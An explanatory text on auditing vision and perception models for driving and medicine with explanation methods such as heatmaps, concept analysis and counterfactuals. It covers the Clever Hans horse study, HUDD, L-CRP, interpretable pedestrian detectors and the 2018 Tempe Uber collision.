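# Auditing safety-critical perception systems with explanation methods

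## What an explanation-based audit is and how it works

An explanation-based audit checks what a neural network's outputs depend on. The auditor uses explanation methods, which trace an output back to parts or properties of the input, and compares the result with a stated expectation of what the output should depend on. The audited networks are mostly perception models, which turn sensor data, usually images, into statements such as "person on the track" or "melanoma". Hospitals use these models to read X-rays and photographs of skin, and makers of driverless trains and cars use them to find people and obstacles.

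In a self-driving car, the later stages of processing all depend on perception. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the car's operation into perception, localization (working out where the car is), planning and control. Perception covers finding the road surface and detecting the objects on it, using data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and ultrasonic sensors. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, the planner receives no information that would make it brake for them.

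A perception model learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled images rather than from a rule that someone has written. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to use any cue that helps it match them. Some cues are sound, such as the outline of a body. Others are shortcuts, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but are not sound reasons for it. For example, if one hospital treats the sickest patients and puts its own marker on every X-ray, a network can do well at identifying sick patients by detecting the marker.

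### What a test score leaves open

Developers test a perception model on images held out of training. They measure its accuracy or its AUC, a score for how well the model ranks cases (for example, sick patients above healthy ones), where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Both measures depend only on the model's outputs, so two models that produce the same outputs from different cues get the same score.

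The problem is worst when the test images come from the same source as the training images, because the shortcut then works in both. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes how the shortcut stays hidden in the held-out data and causes systematic errors once the correlation breaks in use. An external test, on data from a hospital or a route that supplied no training data, is much harder to pass by shortcut. But a second hospital may use markers too, and a drop in the score does not show which cue failed.

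An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. A detector for people near a railway has two cues, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

Score = 1 × person shape + 3 × platform edge − 2

The detector reports a person whenever the score is above zero.

| Scene | Person shape | Platform edge | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a platform | 1 | 1 | 2 | Person (right) |
| Empty open track | 0 | 0 | −2 | No person (right) |
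| Person on open track | 1 | 0 | −1 | No person (missed) |
| Empty platform | 0 | 1 | 1 | Person (false alarm) |

If the test set contains only people on platforms and empty open track, the detector scores 100%. But in one correctly classified image of a person on a platform, the person shape contributes 1 unit of positive evidence and the platform edge contributes 3, or 25% and 75% of the total. An engineer who expected the detector to rely mainly on the person can see the fault before the detector misses someone on open track or stops a train for an empty platform.

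Detectors with the same shares can fail in different ways. If the constant changes from −2 to −3.5, the shares remain 25% and 75%, and the detector still scores 100% on the same test set. But the empty platform now scores −0.5, so it no longer causes a false alarm, while the person on open track scores −2.5 and is still missed. To learn which failures a detector has, someone must change the scene and read the score again.

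A tester could also find the fault without any explanation, by photographing all four combinations of the two cues. But twenty cues have more than a million combinations, and for a real network nobody has a list of the cues. Road-safety standards already treat a good average as insufficient. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, point out that under ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when no component has broken, engineers remain liable for dangerous scenarios missing from the test set. They study a system that detects where a driver is looking. The simulator that supplied its eye images produced very few with the head turned fully to one side, so average accuracy could look high even if the system failed whenever drivers turned their head that far.

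### The horse classifier

The best-known demonstration that explanations can catch such a fault is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). It compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that computes statistics on small patches of an image and feeds those statistics to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a ranking score out of 100) of 81.60 for the deep network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector model.

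The authors then computed heatmaps, also called saliency or attribution maps, which are images that mark how much each pixel or region contributed to one output. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were brightest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed in years of research on the benchmark.

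To confirm it, the team edited the images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer predicted a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model predicted a horse.

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions and failed when he could not see a face. Researchers now use the name for any model that depends on a shortcut.

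The tag was not the only background cue the Fisher vector model used. For each class, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average relevance of pixels outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive relevance. A high ratio means that the decision depends heavily on the background. The ratio was especially high for boats, which the model recognised by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an "aeroplane".

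Inspecting heatmaps one by one is impractical for thousands of images, so the paper's second contribution is a method for sorting them, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy shrinks every heatmap for a class to a small grid, 20 by 20 in the main analysis, and links each one to its most similar neighbours. The matrix $W$ has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the number of links for each heatmap. The method then computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ (in practice, of a normalised version). If the heatmaps fall into completely separate groups, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups. Real data rarely separates completely, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap.

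For the Fisher vector model's horse images, SpRAy found four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and the wooden hurdles of show jumping. In the deep network, which had looked sound, it found a group of aeroplane heatmaps that were brightest along the top and bottom borders of the image. The network required square inputs, so the team had padded oblong photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had come to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method changed the output strongly. The team had missed the problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

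### Four families of explanation

**Heatmaps** answer the question of where in the image the evidence lay. Two recipes recur in audits, and they differ in what they compute.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, works from gradients. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, the method asks how much the score would rise if map $k$ grew slightly stronger, averaged over the map's $Z$ cells:

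$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative values, which probably belong to other classes. In the railway example, suppose there is one map for person shapes and one for platform edges, each with a 1 in a single cell, and the score adds up the cells with weights 1 and 3. The heatmap is then three times as bright on the edge as on the person. The heatmap is coarse because the grid in the networks tested had 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the whole picture.

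Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse study, divides up the output itself. It starts from the final score and passes it backwards through the layers. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ hands it down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

In the simplest case, $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. In the example of the person on the platform, the score to share out is 2. The person contributes 1 and the edge contributes 3, so the person receives 0.5 and the edge 1.5. The shares add up to the score, and with the standard rules this is true at every layer down to the pixels.

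A heatmap can show which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the bright region covers a track worker, the model might be responding to the body or to the orange vest. A heatmap also cannot easily show when the absence of something influenced the output.

**Concept-based explanations** name or illustrate the internal features that a model has learned. In one approach, used by the best-known method of this kind, TCAV, the auditor chooses a concept to test, such as orange vests. The auditor collects images with and without orange vests, records the network's internal activations for each, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights define a direction in the network's activations that represents "orange vest", and the auditor can then measure how the output changes along that direction. Other methods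 do not need the auditor to choose concepts in advance. They group or factorise the activations and show the images that activate each group most, so that a person can name it.

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of both chosen and discovered concepts. Chosen concepts need labelled examples and may leave out the one that matters. Discovered concepts cover more but may mean nothing to a human reader. Some developers build the concepts into the network, which then scores each concept and decides from those scores alone. Such a model is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read its decision steps without a separate explanation method. However, the concept scores can "leak", carrying information that their names do not cover.

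**Counterfactual images** are copies of an image altered just enough to change the model's output. A program searches for the smallest such change, often using a generative model to keep the picture realistic, and the auditor compares the copy with the original. In the railway example, painting out the person on the platform leaves a score of 1, so the output stays "person", while painting out the platform edge gives −1 and flips the output. The counterfactual is therefore the same passenger with no platform edge, which shows that the output depends more on the edge than on the person. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* mentions a medical use, in which researchers generate versions of brain scans with different patient demographics.

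Counterfactual images can show properties that have no location, such as contrast or apparent age. Their weak point is the generator. If it adds a beard and also darkens the background, the auditor cannot tell which change altered the output. The smallest change that alters the output is also only one of many that would.

**Masking or deleting regions** is the crudest family of methods and the easiest to understand. The auditor covers one region of the image, runs the model again, records the change in the score, and moves on to the next region. This measures each region's effect directly, without a theory of how the network works internally. The method fails when either of two cues is enough for a detection, because covering only one changes nothing and both look irrelevant. The filler also adds a new object to the image, which can affect the result, as in the aeroplane case, where the filler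 pixels had themselves become a cue.

### Does the explanation match the model?

All four families of explanation methods can produce convincing pictures that are wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used, whether or not the explanation looks sensible. A heatmap that neatly outlines every horse would be unfaithful if the model was using the tag.

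Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness by checking, over 2,510 images, whether the patches that Grad-CAM marked as important were the ones that changed the model's score when masked. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of three earlier methods but still weak, since 1 would be perfect agreement. A single Grad-CAM map is therefore too unreliable for an auditor to treat as a record of the model's reasons.

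Auditors can check concepts in a similar way. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, extracted concepts from vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. For each of 50 object classes, they neutralised the ten concepts their method ranked as most important by fixing each at its average value. In CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, while neutralising random concepts did not lower it (0.66). In DINO, which was trained on images without labels, neutralising the top ten concepts lowered accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.62. The method evidently captures much more of what CLIP relies on than of what DINO relies on, and a buyer of the tool would want to know that before using it on another network.

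### The audit as a procedure

The auditor first writes down which cues the model should and should not use, and under what conditions. For a vehicle, these conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which the system is meant to work. For the railway detector, the auditor might write that detections should depend on the outline of a body, on platforms and on open track, by day and in rain, and that the platform edge should have no effect. The auditor writes this before looking at any heatmaps, because almost any heatmap looks reasonable to someone who has not yet committed to an answer.

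Next the auditor collects explanations over many images, including images that the model got right. By contrast, HUDD, a method by Fahmy and colleagues, groups the heatmaps of only the images that a network got wrong, so that each group suggests one root cause. It then selects similar images for retraining. On six networks from the car industry, it raised accuracy by up to 30.24 percentage points. HUDD is sensible for debugging known failures, but the railway detector made no errors on its test set, so HUDD would have had nothing to group.

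The next step, grouping, is modelled on SpRAy, which finds the groups but leaves a person to decide which of them are shortcuts. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automate part of that judgement when the auditor already suspects a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex. They train two further models, one for the same task on data balanced for the attribute and one to predict the attribute. They count a region as a shortcut contribution where the audited model's heatmap agrees with the attribute model's beyond what the balanced model accounts for. Grouping these maps image by image, instead of averaging over the dataset, revealed several distinct patterns within one dataset, with different error rates. The method requires someone to name the attribute first. Experiments that plant a shortcut on purpose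 can test whether people notice one that nobody has named.

The auditor uses the groups to form a hypothesis, which should be specific enough to be proven wrong, such as "If we remove the platform edge, most detections on platforms will disappear." The auditor then tests the hypothesis with an intervention, a deliberate change to the image. Comparing scores on images with and without the suspected cue is a poor substitute. In the PASCAL study, both classifiers found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, which could suggest that both used the hurdles. However, the heatmaps highlighted the hurdles only for the Fisher vector model. The deep network was responding to the horses in mid-jump above them. Removing the hurdle without changing the horse distinguishes between these two possibilities. The test also needs a control, such as an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the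 image, in case the model reacts to the editing itself.

If the hypothesis holds, the developer can repair the model or restrict its use. In a small, complete example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on validation images from the same source and reached 82% at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. They did not edit any images to confirm the hypothesis, so the evidence that hair and faces were the cause is that the repair worked. This is decent evidence, but it is available only after the model has been retrained.

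Newer repairs need less new data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* suppresses the suspect concept inside a trained network without retraining it, and reports much better accuracy for the group of images the network handles worst on two of its three benchmarks. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses a large vision-language model, a network that handles both pictures and text, to compare explanations with a human-written specification and produce a correction signal. The method starts with the training images on which the audited model is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than valid cues. This is a plausible way to save effort, but it would miss shortcuts that are hard to learn.

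Restriction means narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). The railway detector could run only inside stations, where it would not have to detect people on open track. This avoids the dangerous error, but the detector would still report a person on every empty platform, and the operator has to decide whether trains can run with that many false stops.

In safety-critical work, the auditor's last step is to record the evidence in the safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case also includes other parts, such as the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The audit contributes the expectation as first written, the groups of explanations, the edited images with their scores, and the repair or restriction that followed. It also has to name the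 exact version of the model. Retraining can remove one shortcut and introduce another, so the old heatmaps are not evidence about the new weights, and the auditor has to repeat the audit.

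## Object detectors for road scenes

The classifiers in the horse study gave one set of scores for a whole photograph. Driving also requires locating objects, so a car's perception model is usually either an object detector, which draws a rectangle called a bounding box around each object and labels it "pedestrian" or "bicycle", or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. A detector can draw dozens of boxes on one image of a busy street, and it may use different cues for each.

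The auditor first has to choose which output to explain. With a detector, relevance propagation can start from the class score of one box and ignore the other boxes. A segmentation model scores each pixel separately, so there is no single score for a bus. The auditor instead adds up the scores of all the bus pixels, or only those on the wheels if the audit concerns the wheels.

The resulting heatmap tends to resemble the model's output, as Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. Their heatmap for a bus covered the whole bus. This happens because a pixel's label depends heavily on the pixels around it, so adding up the explanations for all the bus pixels gives back the shape of a bus. An engineer can see from such a heatmap where the model found a bus, but not why.

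Inspecting the network's internal activations doesn't solve the problem either. In a picture of a horse and rider, the most active features may respond to the rider, even if the auditor asked about the horse. A feature can also be active without contributing to any output.

A missed pedestrian is even harder to audit, because there is no box to explain. The auditor can instead explain a candidate box that scored just below the detection threshold, if the network produced one.

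### Splitting a detection into concepts

L-CRP, a method by Dreyer and colleagues, splits the relevance of one detection among the concepts the network has learned. It treats each channel of a convolutional layer (one of the feature maps that Grad-CAM also uses) as a separate concept.

The method passes relevance back from the class score of one box to a chosen layer and adds up what each channel receives. This gives the contribution of each concept. To find out where in the image a concept got its evidence, L-CRP continues the backward pass through that channel alone. For a channel $c$, the relevance that neuron $j$ hands down to neuron $i$ becomes

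$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The rest is the usual rule of relevance propagation, with $z_j$ for the sum of all contributions to $j$. Repeating this for each channel gives one heatmap per concept.

As with other discovered concepts, a person has to name these, using images in which the channel was most relevant, cropped to the relevant part. For the bus, two of the most relevant concepts were wheels and the yellow-and-black colouring of American school buses. For a horse, one was a "vertical bar" concept, whose heatmap fell on the hurdle the horse was jumping.

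L-CRP was applied to four models that were current at the time. The segmentation models were UNet, trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and DeepLabV3+, trained on everyday photographs from Pascal VOC 2012. The object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, were trained on everyday photographs from MS COCO 2017.

Faithfulness was tested by switching off the most relevant channels one after another and measuring how far the output fell, averaged over 100 predictions. The output should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. Ranking channels by relevance did better than ranking them by peak activation in all four models. With one common variant of relevance propagation, the relevance ranking had a faithfulness score of 4.90 for UNet and 1.34 for YOLOv6, compared with 3.03 and 0.83 for the activation ranking.

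The explanations are long, though. With the same variant, an auditor would have to study between 18% and 42% of a model's channels to account for 80% of the relevance. In a layer with 512 channels, like the one studied in YOLOv6, even 18% means about 90 concepts to examine and name.

### The context score

Once each concept has its own heatmap, an auditor can measure how much of it lies outside the object. The context score of concept $i$ is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or mask, averaged over $n$ images:

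$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\text{positive relevance of } i \text{ outside the object in image } j}{\text{all positive relevance of } i \text{ in image } j}$$

Suppose a pedestrian detector has a concept for the stripes of a zebra crossing. If 9 of the concept's 10 units of relevance lie outside the pedestrian's box in one image, and 7 of 10 do in another, its context score is 0.8. A concept for legs might score 0.05. The horse study had used a similar ratio of outside to inside relevance, but computed it for whole heatmaps, where a strong concept on the object can hide a weaker one outside the object.

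The score is only meaningful for one class at a time, because the same channel can respond to the object in one class and to its surroundings in another. In YOLOv6, a wave-like texture concept responded to blankets on beds, feathers on birds and the water around boats. For detectors, the score also tends to be too low, because a bounding box around a person includes some road, and relevance on that road is counted as relevance on the person.

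Dreyer and colleagues tested the context score by replacing the background with noise, grey or random colour, at full or half strength, and measuring how much each concept's relevance changed. Concepts with high context scores should change most. The correlation between score and change was 0.80 for YOLOv5, 0.71 for YOLOv6, 0.68 for DeepLabV3+ and 0.55 for UNet. The score therefore worked least well on UNet, the only model trained on street scenes. UNet was also weak, with a mean overlap of 35.1% between predicted and true regions, so a carmaker's network might behave differently.

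### Dogs, frisbees and zebra crossings

The context scores revealed several biases in YOLOv6. The model used concepts for kites, horses, beaches and surfboards in splashing water in photographs of people, and concepts for dogs in photographs of frisbees.

They confirmed the frisbee case in two ways. When they painted a dog out of a photograph and filled in the gap, the model no longer detected the frisbee. Repainting can itself disturb a detector, so they also switched off the network's dog channels and left the images unchanged. The frisbee score fell by about 6% in images with a dog and hardly changed in images without one. This drop is modest, so the dog probably affects detection only in borderline cases, such as the repainted photograph.

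The network relied more on people to detect surfboards than on surfboards to detect people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard, so the network had far more opportunity to learn "person" as a cue for "surfboard" than the reverse. In some images, switching off three background concepts was enough to stop the network from detecting the surfboard.

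Testing on more COCO photographs would not have exposed these context biases, because the same pairings occur there too. The study diagnosed the biases but did not retrain the model. Its demonstrations all use everyday photographs, so they show that the method can find context biases in a detector, but not which ones a pedestrian detector has.

A high context score is not a fault in itself. People use context all the time, especially when an object is small or half hidden. An invented pedestrian detector shows how context can be legitimate evidence:

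Score = 3 × visible share of the body + 1 × zebra crossing − 2

As before, the detector reports a person when the score is above zero. A fully visible person scores 1 without a crossing and 2 with one, so the detector finds them either way. An empty crossing scores −1 and causes no false alarm. The crossing changes the result only for someone half hidden behind a parked van, who scores −0.5 on an ordinary stretch of road and 0.5 at a crossing. People do cross there, so this is a sensible use of the cue, even though the crossing supplies 40% of the positive evidence.

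Swapping the two weights makes the detector behave like the railway detector, except that it relies on the crossing instead of the platform edge. It misses a fully visible person away from a crossing and reports people on empty crossings, so in this case the crossing is a shortcut.

Both detectors would have a crossing concept with a high context score. To tell them apart, the auditor has to remove the crossing and see whether the detector still finds a person in plain view, then remove the person and see whether the crossing alone triggers a detection. The auditor should also check whether the association holds throughout the operational design domain, because a cue that works in a city centre may be worthless on a country road with no crossings.

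### Grouping the errors of in-car networks

L-CRP helps an engineer explain a particular detection. A supplier testing a new network may instead have thousands of errors and not know how many different causes produced them. Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD, a debugging method for this situation, with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensing systems for car interiors.

For each test image that the network got wrong, HUDD computes the relevance of every neuron in an internal layer and rescales the values. It then measures the Euclidean distance between these values for every pair of images. A small distance means that similar neurons were relevant to both errors. HUDD then clusters the images, starting with each in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups whose merger adds least to the variance within groups.

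HUDD chooses how many groups to use by plotting the average distance within groups (weighted by group size) against the number of groups and finding the bend in the curve, beyond which adding groups reduces that distance only slightly. It repeats the grouping for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.

One of IEE's networks sorts images of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions. Its errors fell into groups that needed different fixes. In some groups, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions, and more training images of that kind should help. In another, the driver was looking straight ahead, which the network had no label for. Retraining with the same eight labels could not correct these errors, so the engineers would have to add a ninth.

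A simulator had generated the eye images, so the authors could check the groups against its settings. They looked for groups with a distinctive value for some setting that an expert would expect to cause trouble, such as a nearly closed eye. They found one in 13 of 15 groups for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose, and 8 of 14 for detecting closed eyes. The other two head-pose groups contained faces with visible white teeth, which stand out in grey images and had not appeared in any training image. Nobody had listed teeth as a risk beforehand. However, the authors did not edit the teeth out to see whether the errors went away.

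For retraining, HUDD takes a pool of new, unlabelled images and matches each to the group that contains the most similar error. It limits how many images each group may receive:

$$U_i = N \times s \times (1 - a) \times \frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the test set, $a$ the accuracy on it, $s$ a factor set to 0.3, $|C_i|$ the size of the group and $|C|$ the number of all errors. Since $N(1-a)$ equals $|C|$, the formula reduces to $0.3 \times |C_i|$, or three new images for every ten errors in the group. Engineers label only these images. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones.

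The evaluation compared HUDD with two simpler strategies that had the same labelling budget. One retrained the network on randomly chosen new images, and the other on whichever of those images the network got wrong. The last column gives the better of their two results.

| Task of the network | Errors | Groups | Accuracy before | With HUDD | Best simpler strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
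| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

Most of the gain came from having more images. The explanations added between 0.30 and 2.08 percentage points over the best simpler strategy. Even that margin may overstate their benefit, because HUDD selected new images for their similarity to errors in the test set, and accuracy was then measured on the same test set. The simpler strategies did not use those errors. A fair comparison would measure accuracy on a third set of images that played no part in the selection.

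The more convincing benefit is faster diagnosis. An engineer who looks at five images from each group reviews 1.5% to 23% of the errors, depending on the network, instead of all of them.

HUDD was applied to six networks, none of which detects objects in a road scene. Four monitor the driver, one recognises traffic signs, and the one the paper labels "object detection" decides whether a person is wearing glasses. Extending HUDD to pedestrian detectors would mean deciding what to explain when the detector reports nothing. One option would be to adapt the approach used for the landmark network, where HUDD explained whichever of the 27 outputs was furthest from its correct value.

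### Pedestrian detectors that are interpretable by design

L-CRP and HUDD are both methods for investigating what a network has learned after it is trained. In his doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) argues for building the explanation into the detector instead. The thesis brings together work that he and his co-authors published from 2021 onwards, and it starts with the question of which errors matter.

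The usual benchmark for pedestrian detection is the log-average miss rate. It takes the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, $MR_f$, at a set $F$ of fixed false-alarm rates between 0.01 and 1 per image, and forms a geometric mean:

$$LAMR = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\log MR_f\Big)$$

A lower score is better. The standard version counts every pedestrian who is more than 50 pixels tall and no more than 35% hidden, so someone on a distant bench can count as much as someone stepping off the kerb. Feifel instead sorts pedestrians by visibility and distance, with distance zones based on a car's braking distance at different speeds. He treats clearly visible people in the two nearer zones as safety-critical. His stricter measure also counts only "ghost detections" as false alarms. These are boxes with no clear connection to any real pedestrian. It does not count a second box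 around the same person, because that would not make a car brake when no one is there.

The two measures can rank detectors differently. Feifel trained one detector with several feature extractors, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The detector's standard miss rate was 9.6% with an extractor called MDLA and 10.9% with an older one, FPN-ResNet-50. But for clearly visible people in the nearest zone, it missed 2.61% with MDLA and only 1.56% with FPN-ResNet-50. A developer who chose by the benchmark would have picked the version that missed more of the people right in front of the car. Counting misses separately for this group reveals the problem without a heatmap.

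Feifel's first interpretable detector compares image features with learned prototypes. At each position $(i,j)$ on a grid over the image, the network produces a list of $D$ features $Z_{i,j,k}$, and the detector computes the squared distance to each prototype $x^l$:

$$\Delta_{i,j,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(Z_{i,j,k} - x^l_k\big)^2$$

The detector treats a position as the centre of a pedestrian if its features are close to a prototype. Training pulls pedestrian features towards the prototypes and pushes all other features away. This rule is simple, but the prototypes were hard to interpret. When Feifel displayed the pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes, he found it difficult to say how the groups differed.

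The next version therefore uses named concepts. The network learns one reference vector each for head, torso, arm and leg, and labels a pixel "arm" when its features are close enough to the arm vector. A simple rule then checks whether a predicted box contains at least one body part. The distances for body parts and background separated clearly in this network but overlapped heavily in an ordinary network trained on the same task.

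The table gives the stricter miss rate, in per cent, for clearly visible pedestrians. SynPeDS is a set of computer-generated street scenes, and HRNet is a larger feature extractor.

| Test images | Feature extractor | Zone | Ordinary detector | Interpretable detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | MDLA | Nearest | 1.16 | 0.16 (prototypes) |
| Cityscapes | MDLA | Middle | 3.07 | 3.66 (prototypes) |
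| SynPeDS | MDLA | Nearest | 2.71 | 2.44 (body parts) |
| SynPeDS | MDLA | Middle | 1.95 | 1.69 (body parts) |
| SynPeDS | HRNet | Nearest | 3.24 | 3.38 (body parts) |
| SynPeDS | HRNet | Middle | 1.79 | 1.92 (body parts) |

Feifel concludes that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. The results support that conclusion, but not a claim that interpretability makes detectors safer. Performance improves with MDLA but drops slightly with HRNet. The Cityscapes test images contain only 416 clearly visible people in the nearest zone, so one percentage point corresponds to about four people. Feifel also used the test images during training to decide which version of each network to keep, which inflates every score in the table.

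The difference was larger when the detectors moved from synthetic to real images. After training only on SynPeDS, the ordinary detector missed 11.74% of the nearest pedestrians in Cityscapes and the body-part detector missed 9.98%. Further training on unlabelled real photographs cut the body-part detector's miss rate to 3.09%. Ordinary training on labelled real photographs gave a miss rate of 0.24%, so named concepts helped but did not fully make up for the lack of labels.

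A more basic limit is that the design explains the body-part labels but not the boxes. The distances to the reference vectors determine the labels, so they are a faithful explanation of them by construction. The boxes come from a separate part of the network that shares the same features, and, as Feifel acknowledges, the network does not assemble pedestrians from arms and legs. Checking each box for a body part can expose a ghost detection on an empty crossing, but it can't help with a person the network missed because there was no crossing, since there is no box to check. An auditor would still have to edit the scene, as with any other detector.

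### The collision in Tempe

Feifel's detectors process one image at a time, and so do L-CRP and HUDD. But a car has to track people over time, and software outside the perception model does much of the tracking. The best-documented fatal failure of an automated test car happened largely in that software.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed what the software had done. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h.

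The system then labelled her a vehicle, switched between that and "other" several times, and later settled on a bicycle, with a brief return to "other". It never labelled her a pedestrian. Some confusion is understandable, because a person walking beside a bicycle with bags on it is an unusual sight. The label mattered so much because of what the developers had made depend on it.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. For example, if a hypothetical pedestrian is 6.0 metres from the car's lane and half a second later is 5.3 metres from it, she is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will arrive in just under four seconds. With only the second position, the software could not calculate her speed, so it relied on assumptions that depended on the label. It treated an "other" object as stationary and expected a vehicle or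 bicycle in the next lane to continue along that lane, and neither prediction put the pedestrian in front of the car.

Even a correct label might not have been enough. The developers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the software did not assign such people the goal of crossing. This resembles the zebra-crossing problem, but here the reliance on crosswalks came from a design assumption about behaviour rather than a cue learned from images. Although a crosswalk is good evidence that someone may cross, people may still cross where there is none.

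The system recognised that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact. The developers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The Board named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

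An explanation-based audit of the perception model would probably have missed most of this. Heatmaps for individual moments might have highlighted her body when the label was "other" and the wheels when it was "bicycle", and an auditor could reasonably have accepted both. The auditor might have been led to ask about people pushing bicycles, but the heatmaps could not have shown that a change of label erased the object's history, because that happened after the perception model had produced its output.

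A test that follows one object through time would have had a much better chance of finding the failure. The tester stages or simulates a person pushing a bicycle across the road and records the object's label, stored positions and predicted path at every step. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay.

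## Planners that drive from camera images

In Uber's test car, separately written software turned the perception model's labels into a path. An end-to-end planner replaces most of that chain with one trained network that takes in camera images and outputs a path, usually as a short list of points the car should reach over the next few seconds.

An auditor of a planner asks which road users and objects the planned path depends on, rather than which parts of the image produced a box around a pedestrian, as with a detector. A planner can correctly detect a cyclist and then ignore her, or correctly detect a parked van and brake for it unnecessarily. Heatmaps for the detections would not reveal either mistake, so the auditor removes one object at a time and measures how far the path moves.

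Most of these planners are trained to imitate the recorded paths of human drivers. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this produces shortcuts. If drivers in the recordings often slowed down near a particular building, the planner may learn to slow down for the building, much as detectors pick up context bias. Earlier research cited in the paper found imitation learners relying on a brake-indicator light to decide when to brake, even though the light comes on as a result of braking.

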